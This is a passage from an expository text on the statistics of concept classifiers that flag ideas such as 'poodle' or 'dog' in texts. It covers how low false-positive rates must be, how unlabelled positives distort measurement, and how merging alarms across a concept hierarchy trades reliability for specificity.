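To average one false alarm per text, the classifiers would need an average false positive rate of about 0.014%. Showing with 95% confidence that a single classifier is below this rate would take about 22,000 negatives with no false positives. The labels would also have to be extremely clean, even for narrow concepts, because unlabelled positives distort the results at such low rates. Suppose one in 10,000 labelled negatives for *poodle* contains a poodle that nobody labelled, and the classifier detects 90% of them. With a true false positive rate of 0.014%, about 40% of the counted false positives would be correct detections.

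The hierarchy can reduce the number of alarms. If the *poodle*, *beagle* and *terrier* classifiers all output "present" for one text, software could combine them into a single *dog* alarm. One expert in Boggust and colleagues' study suggested something similar for language models, which was to choose the most specific concept whose combined probability is above some threshold. In one of the study's examples, a model split its probability among photographer, magician and other kinds of artist for someone who was a composer, so *artist* was right even though each specific answer was wrong.

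Merging alarms into broader concepts makes them more reliable but less informative, and if taken far enough, every alarm would become *organism*. Merging also doesn't remove unrelated errors, such as a *poodle* alarm on a tax form. A cascade, which checks for *poodle* only after detecting *dog*, would remove many of those, but not false *poodle* alarms on texts about beagles, where *dog* is correct. Monitoring fewer concepts is simpler. With 20 concepts and a false positive rate of 1% for each, a false alarm would occur about once every five texts.
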